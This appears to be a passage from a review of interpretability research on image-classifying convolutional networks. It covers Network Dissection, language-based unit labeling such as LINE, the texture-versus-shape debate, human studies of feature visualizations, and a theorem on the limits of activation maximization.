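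After a random rotation of all 256 units, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The same lenient cutoff applied before and after, so it alone cannot explain the difference. In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on each version of conv5 and got 51.9% accuracy with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They also repeated the rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, where the number of unique detectors fell too, but by less than for Places.

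Zhou and colleagues also give an example that may explain the conflict with Szegedy and colleagues. The photographs that most activated one random combination of units consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit. A few top photographs can make a mediocre detector look convincing. The result supports studying single units, but a random rotation is a weak comparison, because directions chosen more carefully might match concepts better than single units do.

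*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) used training to find such directions in ResNet-18, the smallest of the original ResNets. It learned 512 pairs of directions, and Network Dissection counted 407 detectors for 269 different concepts, including 165 scenes, 66 objects, 22 textures and 11 parts. The study kept the 0.04 cutoff from 2017, so its counts are as lenient as the earlier ones.

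### Units that match no label

Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has labeled. Broden has no labels for curves facing a particular way, so a curve detector like GoogLeNet's 3b:379 could fail the test despite the strong evidence for what it detects. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and it may partly explain why raters accepted so few labels in conv1. Since each unit keeps only its best label, a polysemantic unit that responds to cats and cars would count as a detector of one or the other. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) add in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that Network Dissection conflates matching a concept with being understandable to people.

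Later methods used language instead of the labeled outlines. MILAN (2022) trains a captioning program on human-written descriptions. CLIP-Dissect (2023) matches the photographs that most activate a unit against a large list of phrases. Describe-and-Dissect (2025) uses one program to caption pieces of those photographs and a language model to summarize the captions.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, search for a phrase in a loop, much as activation maximization searches for an image:

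1. Start a list with five ImageNet categories that activate the unit strongly and five random ones.
2. Have a language model propose a new concept based on the list and its scores. From "strawberry" and "cherry", for example, it might propose "red fruit".
3. Generate five images of that concept with a text-to-image program.
4. Run these images through the network, and add the concept to the list with the unit's average activation as its score.
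5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, try one broader summary of the best concepts, and keep the phrase with the highest score.

For one unit, the list began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop ended at "weightlifting". Across the networks in the study, the language model supplied the winning phrase for 25% of units on average. A fixed list of ImageNet categories would not have included any of these phrases.

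Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 units from the final pooling layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the table, AUC is the probability that a newly generated image of the label activates the unit more than a control image does, and 0.5 is chance. The correlation is between the unit's activation on each photograph in a dataset and a separate program's estimate of how well that photograph fits the label. INVERT is another method that combines existing labels.

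| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.081 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.048 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.066 |

LINE performed best on both measures, but its labels look much better on one than on the other. Its AUC of 0.97 means pictures of the concept almost always activate the unit more than control pictures do. Its correlation of 0.081 means the label accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the unit's activation across ordinary photographs. Some of the gap may come from the program that estimates the fit, and a label for a rare object can't predict much about the unit's response to photographs without that object. Even so, the best available label leaves most of a unit's behavior unexplained.

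The AUC may also favor LINE, because the test used the same image generator as the method. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They warn that the search may follow only one meaning of a polysemantic unit. In a separate test on networks trained on Places, they edited the labeled object out of photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching unit's activation almost to zero. These edits remove an object's texture along with its shape, so the test doesn't show which of the two the activation depends on.

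The main LINE experiments do not test the hierarchy. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose late layers because they took it as established that those layers represent high-level concepts.

### Shortcuts in ResNet

ResNet's shortcuts, described earlier, can carry a feature from an early layer through many later ones.

Suppose a channel outputs 4 for a vertical edge. The next block adds 0.2 for the edge and 1 for a new pattern, a small grid. The channel now outputs 4.2 for the edge and 1 for the grid, so activation maximization would probably still produce an edge, and the picture wouldn't show what the block has learned about grids. Visualizations of a deeper layer in such a network therefore don't necessarily show a new level of features.

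In *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, Kobayashi and Shouno (2020) looked for this effect in ResNet-34. For comparison, they trained PlainNet-34, the same network without shortcuts. They ran the ImageNet validation images through both networks and collected each channel's preferred stimuli, the image patches that activate it most. They also averaged all the patches that produced a positive activation.

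In ResNet-34, they found that the same channel had similar preferred stimuli in different layers, and attributed this to the shortcuts. Their main example, channel 18, uses patches of 11 × 11 pixels after the first pooling layer, 27 × 27 in the third convolutional layer and 59 × 59 in the seventh. They judged the similarity only by eye. All three layers come before the first change in the number of channels, where the shortcut has its own layer of weights that can mix channels. The result therefore shows that features can persist early in the network, but gives little evidence about the later layers, where the hierarchy predicts that channels prefer objects.

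In the first pooling layer, 13 of ResNet-34's channels output zero for every validation image, compared with two in PlainNet-34. These silent channels still seem to matter in ResNet-34. When Kobayashi and Shouno added random noise to all 13, the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, rose by 1.27. Adding noise to one channel at a time raised it by 0.024. In PlainNet-34, noise in the silent channels had practically no effect.

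Kobayashi and Shouno speculate that ResNet-34 leaves these channels empty at first so that later blocks can use them for other features. Noise added early would then pass along the shortcuts and mix with those features. If they are right, an image of such a channel at the first pooling layer would show nothing about its role in the network.

They also applied activation maximization to ResNet-34. In the early layers, it showed detectors for lines at particular angles and for contrasting colors, as in other networks. Images made for a whole channel looked better than images made for one position, but changed with the settings. They found both activation maximization and preferred stimuli harder to use in later layers.

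Network Dissection covers more of the later layers. Zhou and colleagues compared all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and selected layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on Places. In every architecture, the higher layers had more object and scene detectors. The overall trend in these labels holds in ResNet too, though its shortcut connections may make the change from layer to layer less distinct.

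### Texture against shape

Network Dissection calls a unit an "object detector" if its activations overlap with an object. The unit could be detecting the object's shape, its surface or something else that usually appears in the same place. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks rely on shape or texture when the two indicate different objects.

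A program repainted objects from 160 photographs with white backgrounds, using textures from 48 other images, such as elephant skin. This produced 1,280 images in 16 categories. To capture a texture, such programs match Gram matrices, the same tables of channel activity that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used to make diverse images. One picture has the outline and features of a cat but the skin of an elephant. People called it a cat, while ResNet-50's top answer was Indian elephant, at 63.9%.

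A network's shape bias is

shape bias = *n*<sub>*s*</sub> / (*n*<sub>*s*</sub> + *n*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *n*<sub>*s*</sub> is the number of images it classifies by shape and *n*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number it classifies by texture. The formula ignores all other answers.

| | Answers by shape | Answers by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
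| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

AlexNet had the fewest unique detectors in Network Dissection but has the highest shape bias of the four networks, so matching more labeled concepts evidently does not make a network rely more on shape.

Geirhos and colleagues present these results as a challenge to the idea that networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. They list Zeiler and Fergus's projections among the evidence for that idea. They also discuss BagNets, modified ResNet-50s whose units can only respond to small patches of the image. With 33 × 33-pixel patches, a BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of 86.4% on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. With 9 × 9-pixel patches, its top-5 accuracy was still 70.0%, so a network can do well on ImageNet without detecting any large object as a whole.

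ResNet-50 can learn to use shape if the training images require it. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original images. So the preference for texture came largely from the training images, not the architecture.

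These experiments concern a network's final answers, so they do not show that late layers lack shape detectors. A network could contain them and give them little weight. The dog-head units in GoogLeNet, which need the head on the correct side of the neck, suggest that some late units do depend on the arrangement of parts. But the experiments make it risky to infer a shape detector from an image that looks like an object, because the network may rely mainly on texture.

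### Repeating the test by other means

Critics have questioned the repainted images. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so each image may contain much more texture than shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the background with white and then gradually restored the texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount restored, and also rose with the size of the object. The 77.9% therefore depends partly on the images used. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that some of the images do not separate the shape of one category cleanly from the texture of the other. Researchers still use the test. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for instance, uses the same formula to score networks whose training was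 intended to make them rely on shape.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes similar criticisms and adds that the original experiment may have encouraged its human participants to answer by shape, because they chose answers by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects. The new study gave its participants written names instead.

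Burgert and colleagues also tested cues without putting them in conflict. They weakened one kind of information at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid, with pieces about 75 pixels wide, disrupts the overall layout, while a 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts of objects. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed color by converting the images to gray. Twenty people took the same test. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

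| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape and has no inherent bias toward texture. But their alterations were not equally strong. By their own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. The difference between 79.5% and 27.6% therefore does not by itself show that local shape matters more than texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations weaken a cue but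 don't eliminate it, and that they can add artifacts.

The two studies also use "texture" differently. For Geirhos and colleagues, a crowd of bottles is a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues limit the word to fine or repetitive surface detail and would count the outline of a bottle as shape. Some of what Geirhos and colleagues call texture is therefore local shape for Burgert and colleagues, and the results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In both studies, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training can recognize many objects from local patterns without the overall layout.

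The 3 × 3 shuffle is the most relevant condition for the hierarchy. ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy when the large pieces were in the wrong places, so it often didn't need a whole, correctly arranged object. Its accuracy dropped sharply with smaller pieces, which suggests that it did need something larger than fine surface detail, such as parts of objects. But people kept 96.5% of their accuracy with the larger pieces, and they can perceive whole objects. A high score therefore shows that the correct layout was unnecessary for these photographs, but a network could still have units that detect it.

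The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture, but the one with modern training kept more than twice as much accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Training therefore affects what a ResNet-50 relies on, and it may also affect what its late units detect.

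## Whether the images help people predict a unit, 2020 to 2021

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe were the first experiments on whether synthesized images help people predict the responses of units in the middle of a network. Participants did the forced-choice task described earlier, with units from GoogLeNet. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesized images and 92% with natural exemplars, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had included the natural exemplars only as a baseline and were surprised by the result.

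### One trial

The synthesized images came from the method in *Feature Visualization*, including its diversity term. Borowski and colleagues also synthesized images that push the unit's activation as low as possible. They measured activation before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, so these images produce strongly negative activations.

Unit 720 in module 5a is an easy example, because its synthesized images show birdlike shapes. A trial with this unit works as follows:

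1. Nine images with very low activations appear on the left of the screen, and nine with very high activations appear on the right. These are the reference images.
2. Two photographs, called query images, appear in the middle. One activates the unit strongly and the other very weakly. Suppose they show a heron and a truck.
3. The participant clicks a number from 1 to 3 below the photograph that they think activates the unit strongly. The number records how confident they are, and there is no time limit.
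4. The screen then shows the correct answer.

With natural exemplars, the trial was the same except that all 18 reference images were ImageNet photographs. In a third condition, participants saw only the two query images. All ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly for unit 720 with both kinds of reference images.

The photographs came from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One query image was always among the 20 that activated the unit least, and the other ranked between 91st and 110th from the top. Borowski and colleagues chose such extreme photographs to measure the best performance people could achieve.

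The first experiment used 45 units. Of these, 36 were drawn at random, one from each of the four branches in each of the nine modules, and the other nine were picked by hand because their images seemed easy to interpret. The ten participants all had some knowledge of convolutional networks. Each participant judged every unit in all three conditions, with new query images each time so that they couldn't reuse an earlier answer.

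The second experiment tested 23 participants, 13 of whom had no such background, on 80 randomly chosen units from five modules. It also varied how many reference images participants saw. In both experiments, a few trials had an obvious answer because one query image was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed only 2 of 180 such trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second, so they were evidently paying attention.

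### Natural exemplars against synthesized images

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later repeated the task online with 260 people, using only units from the 3 × 3 branches. The table gives the share of correct answers in all three experiments. The ± figures are two standard errors, so each range is roughly a 95% confidence interval.

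| Experiment | Reference images | Synthesized | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the laboratory | 9 high, 9 low | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, in the laboratory | 9 high, 9 low | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, in the laboratory | 1 high | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online repeat | 9 high, 9 low | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

Participants did better with natural exemplars than with synthesized images in every comparison. In the first experiment, they were wrong 18% of the time with synthesized images and 8% of the time with natural exemplars. Without any references, they scored close to 50%, so both kinds of images helped. The often-quoted 82% comes from this experiment and is the highest of the four scores for synthesized images. In the second experiment, participants scored ten points lower with the same number of synthesized references.

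Participants were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with natural exemplars than with synthesized images, counting only correct answers. Some found the synthesized images exhausting to interpret, and four said their gut feeling about these images was more reliable than further thought.

Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than the other participants in the second experiment, but found no significant difference between the two groups. Both groups did better with natural exemplars than with feature visualizations.

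Choosing easily interpretable units also had only a small effect. Critics had wondered whether the appealing pictures in publications are typical of a network's units. Accuracy was slightly higher for the nine hand-picked units than for the random ones. The difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone, but it was when Borowski and colleagues combined the two kinds (*p* = 0.035). So hand-picking probably helps a little, but it doesn't explain why people could use the synthesized images at all.

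Accuracy was fairly high in most modules and in all four branches, and it was usually higher with natural exemplars than with synthesized images. The first and last modules, 3a and 5b, seemed slightly harder than the rest. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had mostly dismissed the images from 5b as nonsensical collages. The difficulty of 3a is more surprising, since Borowski and colleagues had expected simple features in early layers to be the easiest to recognize in synthesized images. One unit in 3a seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes, which were surprisingly clear in the photographs but surprisingly unclear in the synthesized images. The researchers suspected that the diversity term and settings they had not adjusted for each layer were partly responsible.

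Participants can match stripes with stripes or dogs with dogs without deciding whether a unit detects a texture, a part or a whole object, so the similar scores across modules are not a test of the feature hierarchy. Borowski and colleagues noticed that the easiest units tended to have clear object parts or shapes in their reference images. They also reported that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly and could not explain how the participants had done it.

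The averages don't show some large differences between units. For unit 451 in module 4d, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthesized images and nine did with natural exemplars. For unit 844 in module 5b, nine chose correctly with synthesized images and four with natural exemplars. Ten answers per unit are too few to be sure of either result, but synthesized images may help people predict some units better than natural exemplars do.

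Participants also rated how well synthesized images explained a set of natural exemplars, from −100 to +100. Borowski and colleagues used three units that seemed easy to interpret, yet the average rating was close to neutral and individual ratings varied widely. After the second experiment, ratings had improved significantly for only one of the three units. People can therefore get useful information from images they don't find intuitive.

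### Covering part of a photograph

Photographs don't show which of their contents activates a unit, but supporters of synthesized images claim that synthesized images do. If all nine natural exemplars for a unit show dogs on grass, and one query image shows another dog on grass while the other shows a bus, a participant will choose the dog whether the unit responds to the dogs' eyes, their fur or the grass. The first task therefore can't distinguish participants who know what activates the unit from those who don't.

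Zimmermann and colleagues designed their second task after reviewers and others commented on the first study. According to their web page about the follow-up, Chris Olah was one of the commenters. The new task is based on the idea that anyone who understands a cause should be able to predict what happens when it is removed.

Both query images are now copies of the same photograph, one of the 20 that activate the unit most. Each copy has a square of uniform color over a different area. The square measures 90 × 90 pixels, about 16% of the image. A computer tries every position for the square and keeps the two that leave the unit's activation highest and lowest. The participant has to pick the copy that activates the unit more.

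For example, a photograph of a dog on grass might give an activation of 10, which falls to 3 with the eyes covered and to 9 with a patch of grass covered. The correct answer is the copy with the grass covered. Both copies show the same dog, so the participant has to know which part of the photograph matters, not just that the unit responds to dog photographs. The second task therefore tests causal understanding more closely than the first.

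Zimmermann and colleagues used 18 of the randomly chosen units from the first study, one from the 3 × 3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each module. They recruited 50 online participants for each of five conditions:

| Condition | Reference images |
|---|---|
| Synthesized | 9 images from activation maximization |
| Natural | 9 photographs that strongly activate the unit |
| Mixed | 5 photographs and 4 synthesized images |
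| Blurred | 9 photographs, blurred except for the most important square |
| None | No reference images |

Participants with synthesized images chose correctly in 67 ± 4% of trials, compared with 66% to 67% in the natural, mixed and blurred conditions and 60 ± 3% without references. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Synthesized images therefore helped a little, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that they conveyed causes better than photographs did. Given the margins of error, the study could have missed a real difference of about five points in either direction.

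People scored 60% without references because they can use general knowledge. For example, they can guess that covering the main object usually matters more than covering the sky. The researchers tested such guesses by scoring simple rules that ignore the unit. Always keeping the main object visible gave 63%, and so did always covering the area with less pixel variation. Both rules came within about four points of the people who had studied nine images of what the unit responds to.

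Low effort by the online participants probably does not explain the small differences. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Zimmermann and colleagues also discarded data from anyone who failed checks on attention and speed. When the first task was repeated online with participants from the same platform, it still showed a large advantage for natural exemplars.

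Accuracy varied much more between units than between kinds of reference images. One unit in 5a, which seemed to respond to yellow and black, was easy in all conditions. For one unit in 3b, participants did clearly worse than chance. Participants tended to do better when the two copies had very different activations. In the dog example, the difference is (9 − 3)/10, or 60% of the original activation, which would make it a comparatively easy trial.

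### Objections to the two tasks

The most obvious objection to the first task is that it favors natural exemplars. The query images are also photographs, so participants may choose the one that looks more like the references. Borowski and colleagues more or less accept this description, writing on their web page about the study that participants are really being asked which central image is more similar to those on the right.

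They reply that the comparison is still fair because the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it responds to natural images. They add that supporters had considered it an advantage that synthesized images could depart from natural ones. If that freedom made the images more precise, it should have helped people make predictions, but it did not.

This is a good defense of natural exemplars as a practical tool. If the goal is to predict which photographs activate a unit, it doesn't matter much whether people succeed by matching or by understanding. But the hierarchy claim requires that participants who saw natural exemplars knew what the unit detects, and this defense doesn't show that they did.

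The second task makes this kind of matching much less useful, since both copies resemble the references about equally. The reference photographs also seldom had the same ImageNet label as the query photograph, so participants could rarely match them by category. The advantage of natural exemplars disappeared in this task, which suggests that some of it had come from overall resemblance. Other differences between the tasks could also have contributed, such as the second task having no references with low activations and giving no feedback during the main trials.

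The second task may also not be sensitive enough to reveal differences between kinds of images. The blurred references show participants exactly which area of each photograph matters most, yet participants who saw them did no better than those who saw other kinds of images. A square of 90 × 90 pixels can hide several features at once, like the gray square in Zeiler and Fergus's test. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the cause of the activation. So the task can't show whether a synthesized image helps someone distinguish an eye detector from a dog-face detector, which was one of the claimed advantages of synthesized images.

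The synthesized images may also have given weak results because they exaggerate the feature. Their activations were usually about ten times as high as those of the natural exemplars. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the synthesis when it reached the activation of a natural exemplar, but the resulting images had much weaker colors and hardly showed any meaningful features. Matching the activations would therefore probably not have made the synthesized images more useful.

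### Extreme photographs

In the first task, the query images came from the top 0.22% and the bottom 0.04% of the validation images, so participants never had to compare two photographs with similar activations. Borowski and colleagues say they made the task easy on purpose, to estimate an upper limit on how helpful feature visualizations can be. They warn that the results may not hold for less extreme photographs, which they planned to study next.

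The 82% figure is useful as an upper limit, but it doesn't measure how well people would predict a unit's response to a typical photograph. That is probably harder, because most photographs that weakly activated the curve detector 3b:379 did not show curves. Someone who had seen only the extremes would have little basis for predicting the response to such photographs.

The low-activation references may also have made the first task easier. A few participants said that they sometimes recognized the photograph that matched the low-activation references and chose the other one, which they could do without knowing what activates the unit. Colin and colleagues later showed that elimination can lift scores above 50%, which complicates comparisons between networks. In the second laboratory experiment, however, natural exemplars still did better when the only reference was a single high-activation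 image (73% against 64%), so elimination can't be the only reason for their advantage.

### Uses that the tasks do not measure

Participants in the second task typically spent between four and nine seconds on a trial and had no tools besides the images. Researchers also use synthesized images to form hypotheses that they test by other means, as in the work on curve detectors. An image could be useful for this even if it is a poor guide on its own.

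Borowski and colleagues accept that their task measures only one kind of usefulness and can't show, for example, whether the images help people compare networks. They also tested only one method of making the images. But *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which applied the task to more networks, defends it as close to how researchers interpret units in practice. Zimmermann and colleagues write on the web page about the follow-up that feature visualizations undoubtedly have an important place in the field.

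That defense is convincing for publications that print a few synthesized images and state what a unit detects, because their readers face much the same task as the participants. Much of the visual evidence for the hierarchy has taken this form. The defense is less convincing for the detailed studies of GoogLeNet's circuits, which used the images only as a starting point.

Many researchers look at synthesized images and photographs together, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did. Zimmermann and colleagues included the mixed condition to test whether this combines the precision of synthesized images with the familiarity of photographs. In the occlusion task, participants who saw both kinds did no better than those who saw only one.

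## Whether networks process the images as they process photographs, 2023 to 2024

The forced-choice tasks measured what people learn from synthesized images, but not how the network processes them. A synthesized image can strongly activate the output for "airplane" through different units from those that photographs of airplanes activate. Such an image would be a poor guide to how the network recognizes real airplanes, even if it looked natural.

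In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proposed a check for this problem and applied it to GoogLeNet. They also argued mathematically that activation maximization can't guarantee correct predictions about a unit unless people already know a great deal about that unit.

### A similarity score for each layer

The check uses images synthesized for category outputs, because researchers know what each output is supposed to detect. For one category and one layer, it works as follows:

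1. Synthesize ten images for the category's output, and collect the validation photographs of that category that the network classifies correctly.
2. Run the images and photographs through the network and record all the layer's outputs for each one.
3. For a synthesized image and a photograph, rank the layer's outputs from lowest to highest and measure how well the two rankings agree (Spearman's rank correlation).
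4. Do the same for pairs of photographs from the same category and pairs from different categories.
5. Put the result on a scale set by the two kinds of photograph pairs.

The last step uses the formula

score = (*s*<sub>vis</sub> − *s*<sub>diff</sub>) / (*s*<sub>same</sub> − *s*<sub>diff</sub>)

where *s*<sub>vis</sub> is the average correlation between synthesized images and photographs of the same category, *s*<sub>diff</sub> is the average for photographs of different categories, and *s*<sub>same</sub> is the average for photographs of the same category. If the three values are 0.22, 0.20 and 0.30, the score is 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. A score of 0 means that airplane images resemble airplane photographs no more than photographs of flowers do, and 1 means that they resemble them as much as other airplane photographs do.

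Synthesized images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, but this alone does not lower the score, because the score compares rankings. Outputs of 1, 2 and 3 have the same ranking as outputs of 10, 20 and 300.

The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues used ten randomly chosen categories and a sample of the possible pairs, because comparing every pair of photographs from different categories would have taken about 1,800 years.

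The result makes it risky to infer from an image made for a category which features the middle layers detect in photographs and pass on to later layers for recognition. For example, if the image for "airplane" and photographs of airplanes produce such different activations in the middle layers, wings in the image may not correspond to anything the network uses there for real airplanes. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization could differ from photographs in its low-level features, but they argue that it should at least match them in the layers that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had associated with parts of objects and more complex concepts.

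The rise in the last third is only limited evidence that the networks process the images as they process photographs. The search directly raises the activation of a category output, so the layers just before that output are likely to respond somewhat as they do to photographs of the category. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in a late layer can result from different activations in earlier layers.

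### What a low or high score means

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This conclusion is broader than their experiment, which tested one method on the category outputs of one network. They did not test images made for single units in the middle layers, such as the curve detectors, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

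The score may also exaggerate the difference. In GoogLeNet's largest layer, each correlation compares 802,816 numbers, one for every channel at every position. Synthesized images often repeat a pattern across the whole picture, so they could activate the right channels in the wrong places and get a low score. Differences in the position of objects also lower the similarity between photographs, but a photograph seldom contains copies of an object everywhere.

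Even photographs of unrelated things share some properties, such as smooth skies and blurred backgrounds, and these contribute to the similarity that counts as 0. An image without these properties could score below 0 if it also had nothing in common with its category, so an image that scores near 0 may still have something in common with its category.

A reviewer asked whether the synthesized images scored low only because they are so unlike the photographs in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the scale with photographs from two other collections: ImageNet-V2, which has the same categories as ImageNet, and NINCO, which contains only things outside those categories. In both collections, photographs of the same category resembled one another much more than synthesized images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The researchers concluded that an ordinary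 change of dataset can't explain the low scores, although the synthesized images might be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is. The comparison matches NINCO photographs only with each other, not with ImageNet photographs, so it doesn't measure how much an unfamiliar kind of image lowers the score.

Some synthesized images score well. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the check with a similar measure, and ordinary visualizations again did badly. But images made by altering a photograph while staying close to its activations in an early layer matched photographs of the category better, on average, than those photographs matched one another. Part of this success is built into the method, because it penalizes departures from the original photograph's activations. *Feature Accentuation* also warns that its images can mislead. For example, changing a photograph of an iguana to activate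 "school bus" could make a viewer think that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana, even though the original photograph had suppressed that output.

Geirhos and colleagues describe another way an image can pass the check and still mislead. Suppose every training photograph of a cow also shows grass, and a unit detects only the grass. A realistic image of cows on grass would pass because it would produce much the same activations as the photographs, but a viewer would probably think the unit detects cows. Natural exemplars, which pass automatically because they are photographs, can mislead in the same way. A high score therefore would not show whether late layers detect objects or textures.

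### What the highest and lowest activations leave open

A low score might only mean that researchers need a better way of making the images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also asked what a perfect version of activation maximization could achieve. They treat a unit as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization shows a viewer the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activation values. The viewer must then predict *f*(*x*) for other images.

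Consider an image with a single pixel, whose brightness *x* runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two units:

*f*(*x*) = *x*

*g*(*x*) = 0.01*x* up to *x* = 0.9, and 9.91*x* − 8.91 above it

The activation of *f* rises evenly, while that of *g* stays near 0 until just before the end.

| Brightness *x* | *f*(*x*) | *g*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
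| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their lowest activation for black and their highest for white, so their visualizations are identical. A viewer who sees only the visualization has to predict the same activation for both. At a brightness of 0.9, a prediction of about 0.45 is wrong by about 0.45 for each unit, and any other prediction is worse for one of them.

Without looking at the images at all, the viewer could always predict the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations. This prediction is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of interpreting the visualization can guarantee anything better. For any unit *f*, there is another unit *f*′ with the same visualization for which the viewer's prediction is wrong somewhere by at least

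(*f*′<sub>max</sub> − *f*′<sub>min</sub>) / 2

The proof uses two functions that differ even more than *f* and *g*. One stays at its lowest value until halfway between the two extreme inputs and then rises in a straight line. The other rises at once, reaches its highest value at the halfway point and stays there. At that point, one outputs the minimum and the other the maximum, so the viewer can't even tell which of the two the activation is closer to. (The flat stretches create ties for the highest or lowest input, but tilting them slightly removes the ties and hardly changes the result.)

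Knowing something about the unit in advance could in principle help, because it rules out some functions. The table summarizes what Geirhos and colleagues proved for different kinds of prior knowledge. "No" means that prediction is not guaranteed to work, though it may in a few special cases.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the viewer predict activations, at least approximately? | Can the viewer tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
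|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is made of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls as the inputs increase (monotonic) | No | No |
| Its graph never bends downward (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
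| It is affine with a single input | Yes | Yes |
| It gives the same activation for every image (constant) | Yes | Yes |

The row for weighted sums seems to conflict with the earlier example of a unit with weights (3, 4), whose best input was a scaled copy of the weights. That example limited the overall length of the input or penalized it. Geirhos and colleagues instead limit each pixel separately, so the best input makes every pixel that matters either fully black or fully white. For example, the functions

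0.9*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1  
0.1*x*₁ − 0.9*x*₂ + 0.9

both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 1). At (1, 1), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a regularizer could make the visualization reliable for such units. A regularizer can thus add information as well as remove it, but they prove nothing similar for deep units.

Showing the viewer several images for each unit does not restore the guarantee. Two functions can have the same five or ten highest points and still differ greatly near them. The argument therefore also applies to natural exemplars.

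### How trained networks behave

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and trained networks may do better than the worst case. Its result for trained networks also covers networks trained on data other than photographs. A function counts as trained if it is the best fit to some set of data, and the proof uses data made up to produce the required function. It does not establish that training on ImageNet produces such functions.

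The theorem also concerns a prediction's largest error on any possible input. Almost all possible images look like noise, so a viewer could correctly predict a unit's response to every photograph and still fail because of one meaningless pattern. Geirhos and colleagues write that other measures of error would give similar results, with constants that depend on the number of input values. GoogLeNet takes 150,528 input values, so the guaranteed error could be very small.

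They reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could plausibly produce. They don't know how often training produces such functions and leave this as an open problem.

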